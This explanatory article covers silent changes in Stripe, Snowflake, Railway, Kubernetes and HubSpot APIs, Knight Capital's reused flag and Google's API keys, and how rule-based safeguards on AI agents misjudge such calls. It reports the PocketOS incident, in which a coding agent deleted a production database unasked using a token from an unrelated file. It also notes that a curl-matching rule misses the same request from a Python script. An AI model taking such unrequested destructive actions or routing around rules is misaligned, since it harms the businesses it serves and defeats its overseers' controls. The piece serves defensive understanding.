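To work out a credit, classic billing uses the subscription's current price, while flexible billing uses the amount Stripe actually billed. The results differ if the business raised the plan without charging for it. Stripe's *Prorations* gives an example:

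1. On 1 April, a customer starts a subscription at 10 dollars a month. Stripe bills 10 dollars.
2. On 11 April, the business moves the customer to the 20-dollar plan with `proration_behavior` set to `none`, so there is no extra charge.
3. On 21 April, the business moves the customer back to the 10-dollar plan with `proration_behavior` set to `always_invoice`, so Stripe settles the difference at once.

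A third of the month remains on 21 April. Under both modes Stripe charges a third of 10 dollars, or 3.33, for the rest of the month on the cheaper plan. Under classic billing it credits a third of 20 dollars, or 6.67:

3.33 − 6.67 = −3.34

Under flexible billing it credits a third of the 10 dollars that it billed on 1 April:

3.33 − 3.33 = 0

The customer used the better plan for ten days for free. Under classic billing, the customer also gets 3.34 dollars of credit for a price they never paid. Stripe doesn't refund such credits automatically, but the business still bears the cost. If an agent ran this promotion for 1,000 customers, the same requests would leave the business owing 3,340 dollars in credit under classic billing and nothing under flexible billing.

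Flexible billing doesn't always favour the business. Stripe's documentation includes two other cases with figures:

| Change during the month | Classic | Flexible | Who is better off under flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a free upgrade, as above | Credit of 3.34 | No credit | The business |
| Cancel one item of a discounted subscription | Credit of 2.50 | Credit of 4.17 | The customer |
| Raise the price of metered usage | Charge of 1.75 falls to 0.75 | Charge of 1.75 | The business |

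In the discount case, a customer has a 10-dollar item and a 20-dollar item, with a coupon that takes 5 dollars off the total. The 10-dollar item's share of the coupon is 1.66, so the customer paid 8.34 for it. If the customer cancels it halfway through the month, flexible billing returns half of 8.34, or 4.17. Classic billing subtracts the whole coupon from the cancelled item and returns half of 5, or 2.50. Stripe describes classic billing as splitting the coupon evenly between the items, which would give 3.75, but its formula and sample response both give 2.50.

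Stripe's *Compare classic and flexible billing mode* gives a usage example in which a customer makes 1,000 API calls at 10 cents per hundred, the price rises to 15 cents, and the customer makes 500 more. Flexible billing charges 1 dollar for the earlier calls and 75 cents for the later ones. Classic billing charges only for usage since the price change, so the business loses the dollar for the earlier calls.

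### Stated arguments whose effect depends on the mode

The billing mode also changes what some explicit arguments do. Suppose an agent creates a 30-dollar monthly subscription that will end after ten days, and sets `proration_behavior` to `none`. Under classic billing, Stripe doesn't treat the short period as a proration, so it invoices the full 30 dollars. Under flexible billing it does, so `none` suppresses the charge and the customer gets ten days free.

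The effect of `always_invoice` also depends on the billing mode. If an agent uses it to add a one-time setup fee to an existing subscription and changes nothing else, classic billing invoices the fee immediately, while flexible billing leaves it pending, possibly until the subscription renews. If the agent instead uses it to add a seat, flexible billing generally includes any older pending items on the same invoice, and classic billing leaves them off. Under flexible billing, a request to charge for one seat can therefore also bill the customer for a setup fee added last week.

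The timing also differs when a customer moves from a free plan to a paid one. Classic billing restarts the billing period that day and creates an invoice. Flexible billing adds the charge to the next regular invoice, which gives the business time to ask for a card.

A developer who makes the agent state `proration_behavior` in every call still doesn't know what the customer will pay, because the amount also depends on the subscription's mode, which Stripe sets when the subscription begins. A business can later migrate a subscription from classic to flexible mode, but not back. Two customers on the same plan can get different credits from the same downgrade request because one subscribed in August and the other in November.

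### How a library upgrade changes the default

The version that answers a request can come from several places, according to Stripe and Stripe's *Versioning*:

- If the request has a `Stripe-Version` header, Stripe uses the version it names.
- If there is no header, Stripe uses the account's default version, which it sets when the account makes its first API request. This normally applies to requests sent with `curl` or Stripe's command-line tool.
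- Recent releases of Stripe's libraries for Node, Python, PHP and Ruby use the version that was current when Stripe published that release, unless the developer chooses another. Releases before Node 12, Python 6, PHP 11 and Ruby 9 use the account's default.
- The Java, Go and .NET libraries are always fixed to the version that was current at their release.

Suppose an agent has a tool called `start_subscription`, which takes a customer and a price. The tool's wrapper uses release 18 of the Node library, which predates the new default. A developer then upgrades to release 20.0.0 for an unrelated reason. According to Stripe's changelog for the Node library, this release, from 18 November 2025, moves the pinned API version to 2025-11-17.clover. The next subscription the agent creates will therefore use flexible billing.

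The model's call, the tool definition and the wrapper's own code are the same as before. A rule that checks the customer and the price gives the same result. The account's default version is also the same, so looking it up in Stripe's settings won't reveal the change. The subscription's first charge may be the same too, and the difference may only appear weeks later, when a customer changes plan mid-month.

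Stripe names its major releases, such as Basil and Clover, and says that monthly releases under the same name contain only compatible changes. Moving from one Clover version to another therefore shouldn't change the default billing mode, but moving from Basil to Clover does. Stripe's *Enable increased flexibility for subscriptions* warns that an upgrade will change the default, and advises businesses that want classic billing to request it explicitly.

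That advice works for new subscriptions, but it complicates the rules that restrict an agent's calls. Claude Code's built-in argument rules cannot match nested values such as `billing_mode.type`, so a user would need a hook to check the mode. A rule that always requires the argument would also break some valid calls. Stripe returns an error if an agent specifies a billing mode when creating a schedule of future changes from an existing subscription, because the schedule inherits the subscription's mode.

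Stripe lets a business undo an upgrade of its account's default API version for 72 hours, but this only helps with later subscriptions. A subscription that became flexible in the meantime can't return to classic billing, so the business would have to create a new subscription.

Tests can mislead here, as they could with Buttondown's keys, because Stripe's sandboxes (test environments) have their own default API version. A sandbox that copies the live account's settings normally inherits its version, but a blank one starts on the latest. If the agent's wrapper relies on the account default, a developer could test the April promotion in a blank sandbox, get a total of zero, and then give away $3.34 per customer on a live account that still uses classic billing. A wrapper that specifies the API version in every request would behave the same way in both.

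### A Bubble plugin on two Stripe accounts

Users of Bubble, a service for building apps without writing code, appear to have run into this default. In *New Stripe API Version Incompatible With Bubble Plugin*, a thread on Bubble's forum, a user called Reece described using the official Stripe plugin with several apps. The plugin created classic subscriptions on accounts with version 2025-06-30.basil, but flexible ones on a new account with 2025-11-17.clover.

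Creating a subscription succeeded in both cases, but when the app tried to update a flexible subscription, Stripe returned an error that mentioned the billing mode. Another user explained that the plugin's update action sent the older `plan` and `quantity` parameters, which don't work with flexible subscriptions.

The same user suggested setting the default billing mode to "Classic" in Stripe's Dashboard, the website where businesses manage their accounts. Reece replied that it already was. This didn't help because, according to Stripe's documentation, the Dashboard setting has no effect on subscriptions that a program creates through the API. It applies to subscriptions that people create in the Dashboard and to those from payment links made there.

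Neither Bubble nor Stripe confirms the diagnosis in the thread, but it closely matches Stripe's description of the default. The plugin presumably followed each account's default version, which would explain why only the newer account had the problem. According to another user, Bubble suggested calling Stripe's API directly, or deleting the subscription and creating a new one. Replacing the subscription avoids the failed update, but the new one would presumably be flexible too, since the default still applies.

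The error at least revealed the change. If the plugin had sent parameters that flexible subscriptions accept, the updates would have succeeded, and some customers might have paid different amounts without anyone noticing.

### Snowflake's billed snapshots

Customers of Snowflake, a cloud data company, can run their own software there in containers and give it block volumes, which work like disks. Until 2026, deleting a block volume removed the data and ended the charge for storing it. Deletion still does both, but Snowflake now saves a snapshot of the volume's contents first, keeps this copy for seven days by default, and charges the customer for storing it.

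Snowflake's *Snowpark Container Services job service* describes this as protection against accidental deletion. If an agent deletes the wrong service, someone has a week to create a new volume from the snapshot. Before the change, the data would have been lost unless the customer had a backup. For most customers, that protection is probably worth paying for a week of storage.

Snowflake's *Using block storage volumes with services* lists three commands that delete volumes:

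- `DROP SERVICE ... FORCE` removes a service.
- `ALTER COMPUTE POOL ... STOP ALL` stops everything that runs on a group of machines.
- `ALTER SERVICE ... RESTORE VOLUME ... FROM SNAPSHOT` replaces a volume's contents with an earlier copy.

A safeguard that looks for "drop" or "delete" in the agent's command would catch only the first command. None of the commands has an argument for the new snapshot. The customer can turn the snapshot off by setting `snapshotOnDelete` to false in the service's specification, but somebody may have written that specification months before the agent deletes anything. The setting defaults to true for ordinary services and false for jobs, which run a task and then finish.

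Snowflake's documentation is inconsistent about when the charge ends. *DROP SNAPSHOT* says a customer stops paying once a snapshot is gone, but the storage guide adds a further retention period, one day by default, during which billing continues. A snapshot that nobody touches is therefore billed for seven or eight days of storage, depending on which document is right.

One deletion is unlikely to cost much, but an agent can repeat it many times. Suppose an agent rebuilds five test services every night, each with three block volumes. The rebuilds leave 15 snapshots a night, so the account holds 105 after a week. Snowflake allows 100 snapshots per account, and the storage guide doesn't explain whether automatic snapshots count towards that limit or what happens if a deletion would exceed it. The developer could avoid the problem by setting `snapshotOnDelete` to false for the test services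 and leaving it on for the real ones.

### How the change reached every account

According to Snowflake's *Behavior change announcements*, the company groups such changes into numbered bundles and introduces each bundle in three stages. At first a bundle is off, and an administrator can turn it on for testing with the function `SYSTEM$ENABLE_BEHAVIOR_CHANGE_BUNDLE`. It is then on by default, and an administrator can turn it off with `SYSTEM$DISABLE_BEHAVIOR_CHANGE_BUNDLE`. In the last stage it is on for everyone, and administrators can no longer turn it off.

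The snapshot change belongs to bundle 2026_01, which Snowflake introduced between 19 and 23 January 2026, turned on by default in early March, and made permanent in the release of 3 to 8 April, according to Snowflake's *10.12 Release Notes (with behavior changes)* (2026). Stripe customers can keep classic billing by staying on a version from before September 2025, but Snowflake customers can no longer turn off this bundle and can avoid the snapshots only by changing each service's specification.

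The stages give careful teams time to test. From January, a developer could turn the bundle on in a test account and run the agent's usual commands. But a deletion succeeds with or without the bundle, so the developer would notice the difference only by looking for new snapshots or waiting for the bill.

The announcement was easy to overlook. Snowflake's *2026_01 Bundle (Generally enabled)* (2026) lists the change as "Snowpark Container Services job service: Retention time increase" and rates its impact as medium. That entry's title doesn't mention deletion or billing, and it refers to job services, which the change doesn't affect. The same bundle has a much clearer entry, "CREATE INTEGRATION commands: ENABLED parameter defaults to TRUE". Snowflake also warns that its list may omit last-minute or emergency changes, and that it may not announce changes it expects to have little effect on users.

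## Delete calls that remove more, or less, than before: Railway, Kubernetes and HubSpot

Snowflake's snapshots changed what a deletion costs, but the deleted volume still disappears at once. At Railway, which hosts applications and databases, a request that used to destroy a volume immediately now leaves 48 hours to recover it. Kubernetes changed whether deleting one object also deletes the objects that depend on it. HubSpot, which sells customer-management software, began to refuse some deletions that it used to carry out. The Railway and HubSpot changes protect callers from accidental loss, but the Kubernetes change can take down a running website.

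### Two ways to delete a volume on Railway

A Railway volume is a disk that keeps its contents when the software using it restarts, so customers often store databases on one. A program deletes a volume by calling `volumeDelete` in Railway's API with the volume's ID, and Railway returns `true` if the request succeeds.

Until late April 2026, this call destroyed the data immediately. The dashboard, Railway's website for managing projects, offered a soft delete, which is a deletion that someone can undo for a stated time before the provider removes the data. When a person deleted the same volume there, Railway put it in a queue and emailed a link for restoring it within 48 hours.

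Railway had documented both behaviours, but on separate pages. *Manage Volumes with the Public API* warned that the call would permanently delete the volume and its data, while the general volumes page described the 48-hour window. A developer who had read only the general page could easily have assumed that the window also applied to deletions through the API.

One customer lost live data through the API on 13 April. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes a database that would not start because two volumes occupied the same location. The customer tried to fix this by deleting one with `volumeDelete`, but deleted the wrong one. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window "only applies to deletions made through the Railway dashboard UI". The post doesn't mention an AI agent, and the thread records no recovery.

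### The PocketOS deletion

Eleven days later, on 24 April, an AI agent made the same call. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one that customers use, in nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Rental companies lost reservations and new sign-ups, and some couldn't find records for people who had arrived to collect a car.

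Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* quotes an account published by Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS. The agent was working on a routine task when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found a token, a secret string that authorises API requests, in a file unrelated to the task and used it to send `volumeDelete` with the volume's ID. Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.

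Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it also permitted deletions. Railway's own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project, or to one environment within it, such as staging (a copy of the system for testing). Abdelwahab concedes that the process of creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

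When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and that it had not read Railway's documentation. This is weak evidence of the cause, since a language model can produce a plausible explanation unrelated to its earlier action. But the mistake it described is easy to make, because the request contained an ID beginning `3d2c42fb` and nothing to indicate whether the volume belonged to staging or production.

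On 24 April, `volumeDelete` did what its documentation described. The problem was that deleting a volume could be undone in the dashboard but not through the API, which the agent used. Railway made the silent change only after this incident, in response to it.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* later reported that Railway had restored the data, apparently in full. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still didn't know whether Railway could recover anything. Crane had written that Railway stored backups inside the volume, so deleting the volume deleted them too. According to Abdelwahab, the API call had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, but Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disasters such as a data centre failure.

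A customer could not have counted on that outcome. PocketOS had no button to press and no promised date, and antjanlaban had received a flat refusal less than two weeks earlier.

### What `true` means now

Railway's *Changelog #0288* announced that volumes deleted through the API would now remain recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted in the dashboard already did. Abdelwahab adds that Railway delays deleting the backups too. The call still has the same name, takes the same ID and returns `true`. If an agent repeated the PocketOS call today, Crane would have two days to cancel the deletion.

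An agent can't tell from either the old result or the new one whether the data still exists. Glama's *volume delete* lists the code of a tool that lets agents delete Railway volumes. The tool converts `true` into the message "Volume deleted successfully". That message would have been the agent's only feedback both in April, when the data was gone, and in May, when it was still recoverable.

The same ambiguity confused people. In August 2026, meirelon reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that Railway's command-line tool and API both indicated that a volume had been deleted when it was still there. The customer had moved a database to another region and deleted the old service, which left its volume detached and invisible in the dashboard. Five attempts to remove it seemed to fail. The customer also complained that Railway was still charging about two cents a month for the volume.

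Railway's automated reply explained that the deletion had worked and that the volume was in its 48-hour waiting period. meirelon accepted this and withdrew the main complaint, but suggested that a message such as "queued for deletion" would have ended the investigation at the first attempt. About a week later, alfer-svg (2026) described six methods that had failed in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* and got the same explanation. Railway gave a time for the final removal and said nobody could make it happen sooner.

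These two reports therefore describe deletions that worked as Railway intended. The billing complaint is harder to settle because neither reply addresses it. Before the API changed, an employee in another thread, *Volumes still being calculated after removal*, had called the continued usage figures a display bug and promised that the customer wouldn't pay for the removed volumes. For meirelon's volume, two extra days would cost roughly a tenth of a cent.

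A volume that reappears may not be in the 48-hour window. In *Volume removal not persisting*, a customer removed a volume with two tools. Both reported success, but the volume came back each time. Railway replied that the service still had the volume attached, which leaves the cause unclear.

### Agents that check whether a deletion worked

Suppose a developer has told an agent to list the volumes after every deletion and try again if the deleted one is still there. This check was sensible before the change, but the volume now stays on the list for two days, so the agent will treat the deletion as failed and keep trying, as both customers did.

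Repeating `volumeDelete` seems to do no harm, but a persistent agent may try something else. meirelon and alfer-svg each attached the old volume to a new service and then deleted the service. Another customer, chloedaly (2026), in *Volume ID*, asked Railway to force out an old volume that was supposedly stuck where a new one had to go. The old volume was already gone, and the one in its place was a healthy replacement holding about 2.6 GB. An employee warned chloedaly not to use the "Swap Volume" option, which would have detached the live data. An agent might have tried to remove the volume without asking Railway first.

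A better check would look for a deletion date. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a customer's volume list includes a line with "Deletes on" followed by a date and time. The agent could treat a volume with that line as deleted.

In the same thread, the customer tried to undo a deletion but lost the data. After accidentally deleting a development database, they attached the volume to a service to recover it. The command reported success and the list showed the volume as "Ready", but the customer still couldn't access the files. Railway explained that deletion freezes a volume, and that the way to restore it is through the link Railway emails to the workspace's administrators.

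An agent that can't read an administrator's email can't use this link. If it deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on Friday, the window closes at 6 p.m. on Sunday, possibly before anyone has opened the message. The new behaviour is much safer than immediate deletion, but it protects the customer only if a person notices the deletion in time.

The delay can also interfere with ordinary work. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer on the free plan couldn't install a new copy of an application because the old volume still counted towards the account's limit. The customer was told that customers can't force the deletion themselves. An agent that deletes a service and rebuilds it in one run could hit the same limit.

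### Rules written for immediate deletion

The change affects safeguards differently depending on what their authors assumed:

| Rule | Before the change | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Block every `volumeDelete` | Prevents permanent loss | Also blocks deletions that an administrator could undo |
| Allow `volumeDelete` because customers have 48 hours to undo it | Permits permanent loss | Correct, if an administrator sees the email |
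| Confirm erasure to the user as soon as the call returns `true` | Correct for the live volume | Premature by up to 48 hours |

The rule that blocks every call is now stricter than it needs to be. A developer might relax it for test data and keep it for a customer database, but the volume's ID alone doesn't distinguish the two. The rule would need a list of test volumes, or the agent would need a token that works only in the test environment.

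The rule about erasure fails in the opposite way. If a user asks an agent to delete personal records, the agent may report that they are gone while Railway still holds them in a recoverable form. An accidental deletion is usually worse than a two-day delay, but a user who has promised immediate erasure needs to know about the delay.

Simple rules about commands could also have stopped the PocketOS request. Abdelwahab reproduces it as a `curl` command, which a rule in Anthropic's sample settings for Claude Code would have denied. That rule would not have matched the same request sent from a short Python script.

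### One Deployment and three pods

In Kubernetes, a Deployment keeps a chosen number of identical pods running. It does this through another object, a ReplicaSet, which replaces pods that fail. The Deployment owns the ReplicaSet, and the ReplicaSet owns the pods. When someone deletes the Deployment, Kubernetes can either delete these dependents too or leave them in place.

A caller can make the choice with an argument called `propagationPolicy`:

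- `Background` deletes the Deployment immediately and its dependents afterwards.
- `Foreground` deletes the dependents before the Deployment.
- `Orphan` deletes the Deployment and leaves the dependents running.

If a Kubernetes delete request omits the argument, the result has depended on which version of the API the caller uses. *Core Workloads API GA* (2018) explains that the default was to orphan the pods before `apps/v1`, the stable version introduced in release 1.9. According to *Garbage Collection*, a page from the project's documentation after that release, Kubernetes orphaned dependents by default under `extensions/v1beta1`, `apps/v1beta1` and `apps/v1beta2`, and deleted them by default under `apps/v1`. The *Garbage Collection* page for release 1.36 still gives background deletion as the default.

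Suppose a Deployment called `shop` runs three pods that serve a website. The team's agent has a tool called `delete_deployment`, which takes a name and, optionally, a `propagationPolicy`. The agent supplies only the name, and the tool's wrapper sends this request:

`DELETE /apis/apps/v1beta2/namespaces/default/deployments/shop`

Kubernetes deletes the Deployment, but the ReplicaSet and its three pods stay, so the website keeps working. A developer then updates the wrapper to the stable version, and the same call from the agent produces this request:

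`DELETE /apis/apps/v1/namespaces/default/deployments/shop`

Now Kubernetes deletes the Deployment, the ReplicaSet and all three pods, and the website goes down. The address contains a different version, but the agent didn't write it.

The team may have wanted to keep the pods, for example to replace a faulty Deployment without interrupting the website. It could delete only the Deployment, then create a corrected one that takes over the running pods. In the older versions, a delete request with no policy left the pods running.

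The response to the request would not show the difference. In the background deletion example in Kubernetes' *Use Cascading Deletion in a Cluster*, the server returns "Success" with the Deployment's name and kind, and nothing about the pods. Because Kubernetes removes the pods in the background, an agent that lists them straight afterwards might still find all three and wrongly report that the website had survived.

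Now suppose the developer has added a rule that blocks any call with a `propagationPolicy` of `Background` or `Foreground`, knowing that both delete the pods:

| API version | `propagationPolicy` in the call | Pods left | Verdict of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `apps/v1beta2` | Omitted | 3 | Allow |
| `apps/v1` | Omitted | 0 | Allow |
| Either | `Orphan` | 3 | Allow |
| Either | `Background` | 0 | Block |

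Under `apps/v1`, the rule blocks explicit requests to delete the pods, but an agent can still delete them by leaving out the argument. The developer can fix this by allowing only calls that specify `Orphan`, which has the same effect under both versions.

A rule written even earlier could miss the explicit calls as well. According to the release 1.4 version of *Garbage Collection*, a caller had to set a different argument, `orphanDependents`, to false to delete the dependents. The Kubernetes design proposal that introduced `propagationPolicy` allows a request to contain either argument but not both. A rule that looks only for `orphanDependents=false` would therefore let `propagationPolicy=Background` through.

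### When the wider deletion is better

For an agent that cleans up after tests, the new default is an improvement. If the agent deletes twenty test Deployments with three pods each without specifying a policy, `apps/v1` deletes the 60 pods too, while the older versions would leave them running on the company's machines.

A safeguard written for the older behaviour might require the agent to delete leftover pods as a second step. Now that no pods are left over, that step may produce "not found" errors that the agent mistakes for a failed clean-up. This is a much smaller problem than an unexpected outage.

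Kubernetes also had different defaults for two ways of deleting the same thing. An older Chinese edition of *Garbage Collection* notes that direct API requests orphaned dependents by default, whereas `kubectl`, the project's command-line tool, deleted them. A developer who tried `kubectl delete deployment shop` would have seen the pods deleted, and might have expected the agent's API request to do the same. The `apps/v1` default made the two consistent, as Railway later did with its API and dashboard.

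Some exceptions remain. The Kubernetes design proposal makes the default depend partly on finalizers, markers on a stored object that list work to finish before it is deleted. An object's existing finalizers can therefore change what a delete request does, even if the request doesn't include them. TechTarget's *Configure Kubernetes garbage collection to get rid of waste* reports that Jobs, objects that run a task to completion, still orphan their pods by default. A developer who expects Jobs to follow the rule for Deployments could leave finished pods behind, which slows the system if enough build up.

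### HubSpot's check on pipelines in use

HubSpot's customers use pipelines to track sales deals and other records, such as support tickets. A sales pipeline is a series of stages, perhaps from first contact to signed contract, and each deal is at one of them. Until September 2026, a program could delete a pipeline through the API even if it contained deals.

From version 2026-09 of its API, HubSpot checks whether a pipeline or stage is in use before deleting it, for example because it contains records or an automated workflow refers to it (HubSpot, 2026). If it is in use, HubSpot refuses the request. According to HubSpot's *Pipeline and pipeline stage delete endpoints will validate references by default* (2026), the settings page on its website already blocked such deletions, so the API had weaker safeguards than the website, as at Railway.

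HubSpot made the change by changing the defaults of two existing arguments. `validateDealStageUsagesBeforeDelete` controls the check for deals, and `validateReferencesBeforeDelete` controls it for everything else. In June, HubSpot's *Delete a pipeline* listed both defaults as false for version 2026-03, as did an older HubSpot reference page for version 3 of the API. The current reference, HubSpot's *Delete pipeline*, lists both as true.

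The new version has shipped. HubSpot's *Pipelines API V1 Sunset* (2026) gave 9 September as the general release date, and HubSpot last updated the current reference page that day.

Existing programs keep the old behaviour until somebody switches them to a newer version, because the version is part of the request's URL. HubSpot promises in *Introducing date-based API versioning* that a released version will get only critical bug fixes and security updates, and it supports each version for at least 18 months. A program that uses version 2026-03 can therefore still delete a pipeline full of deals without a warning.

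A program that moves to 2026-09 will get a 400 error if it tries the same thing. HubSpot's change is the least silent of the three because the affected calls stop working and the people who run them can find out why. HubSpot classed it as a breaking change and told developers how to keep the old behaviour.

### The parameter with two spellings

The announcement's example of how to bypass the check misspells the argument for deals, leaving out the "s" after "Usage". The announcement usually spells it `validateDealStageUsagesBeforeDelete`, as does the current reference.

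The effect of the mistake depends on the version. Suppose an agent tries to delete a sales pipeline that still contains 40 deals. HubSpot doesn't document how its API handles unrecognised arguments, so the table shows what happens if the API ignores the misspelled one, as many services do.

| Version | Argument in the request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2026-03 | None | HubSpot deletes the pipeline |
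| 2026-03 | `validateDealStageUsagesBeforeDelete=true` | HubSpot refuses |
| 2026-03 | `validateDealStageUsageBeforeDelete=true` | HubSpot deletes the pipeline |
| 2026-09 | None | HubSpot refuses |
| 2026-09 | `validateDealStageUsagesBeforeDelete=false` | HubSpot deletes the pipeline |
| 2026-09 | `validateDealStageUsageBeforeDelete=false` | HubSpot refuses |

In version 2026-09, if a developer copies the misspelled example to turn the check off, the check stays on and the API does not delete the pipeline. In version 2026-03, if a developer uses the same spelling to turn the check on, it stays off. A safeguard that requires the misspelled argument will approve this request, and the API will delete the pipeline.

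HubSpot didn't list the argument for deals in its announcement until 23 July. Developers who read the announcement before then may know only about `validateReferencesBeforeDelete`, which is for other kinds of record. If they set it to true for a deal pipeline in API version 2026-03, it presumably won't check the deals.

### Rules for deleting pipelines

A developer who knew that the old API made no checks might have blocked every request to delete a pipeline. On version 2026-09, that rule also blocks harmless deletions and those that HubSpot would refuse anyway. It is more dangerous to let the agent omit the arguments because the current reference says both checks are on by default. That is safe on version 2026-09, but a wrapper that still uses the 2026-03 address would delete the pipeline without either check.

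Requiring the correct argument to be `true` works on both versions. It also stops an agent from responding to the error by setting it to `false`, which would be equivalent to adding Buttondown's confirmation header.

The error creates another risk that this rule doesn't cover. HubSpot advises users to remove whatever refers to the pipeline before trying again. A person would probably move the 40 deals to another pipeline, but an agent could follow the advice by deleting them. The developer should therefore also restrict the tools for deleting deals, or make the agent stop and ask when HubSpot refuses the request.

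A rule that covers only delete requests would also miss some deletions. HubSpot applies the new check to PATCH requests, which edit part of a pipeline, and to PUT requests, which replace all of it. This suggests that an agent can remove a stage by sending a new version of the pipeline without it. For example, an agent asked to rename one stage of a five-stage sales pipeline might send a replacement that lists only four. On 2026-03 the missing stage would probably disappear even if it contained deals, and the call would look like an ordinary update.

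More programs will get the new check as HubSpot retires its older API versions. Version 1 of the Pipelines API stops working on 4 December 2026, and HubSpot (2026) announced in September that it would end support for versions 1 to 3 of its APIs, with enforcement a year later. HubSpot recommends that users of the old Pipelines API move to 2026-09, but it also accepts a move to 2026-03, where the check is still off by default.

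## Values that kept their form and changed their meaning: Knight Capital's flag and Google's API keys

A value can also change meaning when a request sets it explicitly, as `false` apparently did in Google Calendar. In 2012 a reused setting contributed to a loss of more than 460 million dollars at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker. Knight was running ordinary trading software, not an AI agent, but a regulator investigated the loss and published a detailed account of the events. More recently, API keys that Google had told developers they could safely put in public web pages became credentials for its AI models.

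### How Knight's flag got a second meaning

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) is a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight's order router, called SMARS, took in customers' orders and sent them on to stock exchanges, splitting an order into smaller ones where necessary. One of its functions, Power Peg, had a counter that told it to stop once the customer had all the shares. A flag, which is a yes-or-no field, switched Power Peg on. The flag got its second meaning in four steps:

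1. In 2003, Knight stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code. It didn't test Power Peg again, so nobody noticed that the function could no longer tell when to stop.
3. In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. This code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it used the same flag.
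4. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight, and nobody checked the work.

On 1 August, the same flag therefore had two effects, depending on which server an order reached:

| Code on the server | Flag | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Old code, before 2003 | Yes | Power Peg fills the order and stops |
| New code, on seven servers in 2012 | Yes | The order goes through the new programme |
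| Old code, on the eighth server in 2012 | Yes | Power Peg keeps sending orders without stopping |

Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but didn't pass this on to the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%, so other investors also got better or worse prices than they should have.

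### The emails and the rollback

Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, orders that some customers had sent for early trading caused an internal system to email staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Power Peg was a function that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier. A group of employees got 97 of these emails before the open, but Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them.

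Once the market opened, Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they rolled back the new code on the seven servers where it was working. New orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", so Power Peg started on those servers too. The old code had been safe for nine years only because nobody was setting the flag. To make the rollback safe, Knight would have had to stop sending flagged orders first.

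### What the SEC found missing

Knight checked orders before they reached the router. The 212 orders contained little for those checks to flag, because they were ordinary customer requests. An argument-keyed safeguard on an AI agent also checks a request before it reaches the system that produces the effect.

The SEC found that Knight lacked several checks later in the order process. Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. That comparison would not have depended on the flag's meaning, since an order for 500 shares should never produce trades in 50,000. Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unmatched trades piled up, but nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded it. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen at the opening, but the screen didn't display the limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind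 when trading was heavy.

A second technician could have spotted the missed server, and a test in 2005 could have revealed the counter no longer worked. Knight also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. It had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 after a trading desk accidentally traded on test data, but it fixed only the causes of that incident and didn't review its controls more widely.

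Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

The reused flag was only one cause of the loss. If the technician had updated all eight servers, the reuse would have done no harm, and if the counter had still worked, Power Peg would have stopped after filling each order. The SEC criticized Knight for missing checks, not for reusing the flag. But a new flag would probably have prevented the loss even with one server out of date, because nothing would have triggered Power Peg in the old code.

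Knight controlled both the program that set the flag and the servers that acted on it, whereas the developer of an AI agent usually controls only the program that makes the calls. If a provider changes the meaning of a field and updates its servers gradually, identical calls can have different effects within the same minute. Testing may not reveal this. If one server in eight is outdated and each call is equally likely to reach any of them, ten test calls would all reach updated servers about a quarter of the time.

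A provider can also announce a value's new meaning in advance. From 1 December 2026, Google will route requests for `gemini-2.5-pro` to `gemini-3.8-flash` and charge the newer model's rates, according to TecAdmin's *Gemini 2.5 Pro & Flash Shutdown on 1 Dec 2026* (2026).

### Google's public keys

When a website shows a Google map, the page's code contains an API key, a string beginning with `AIza` that identifies the customer's project Google should bill. Every visitor's browser downloads the key along with the page. At the end of February 2026, Google was still telling developers in its Maps instructions to put the key in the page's HTML, and a checklist for Firebase, its platform for building apps, still described Firebase keys as "not secret" (PPC Land, *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI*, 2026).

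The same kind of key can also authorise requests to Gemini, Google's family of AI models. In February 2026, the security company Truffle Security published an investigation by Joe Leon of how this affected keys that were already public. The problem develops in three steps, according to Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*:

1. A developer creates a key for a map and puts it in a public web page.
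2. Perhaps years later, a colleague enables the Gemini API in the same Google Cloud project to try out an idea.
3. The key in the web page now works for Gemini too, and Google doesn't warn anyone.

Anyone who copies the key from the page can then send Gemini requests at the owner's expense. They can also download files the owner has uploaded to Gemini, or use up the project's quota so that the owner's requests fail.

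According to Google's Firebase documentation, a key works for every enabled API if it has no API restrictions, which list the services a key may call. A key restricted to Maps would not have gained access to Gemini, so PPC Land's description of this as affecting every key in the project is too broad. But the Google Cloud console created unrestricted keys by default, so many developers who followed the basic instructions probably had one.

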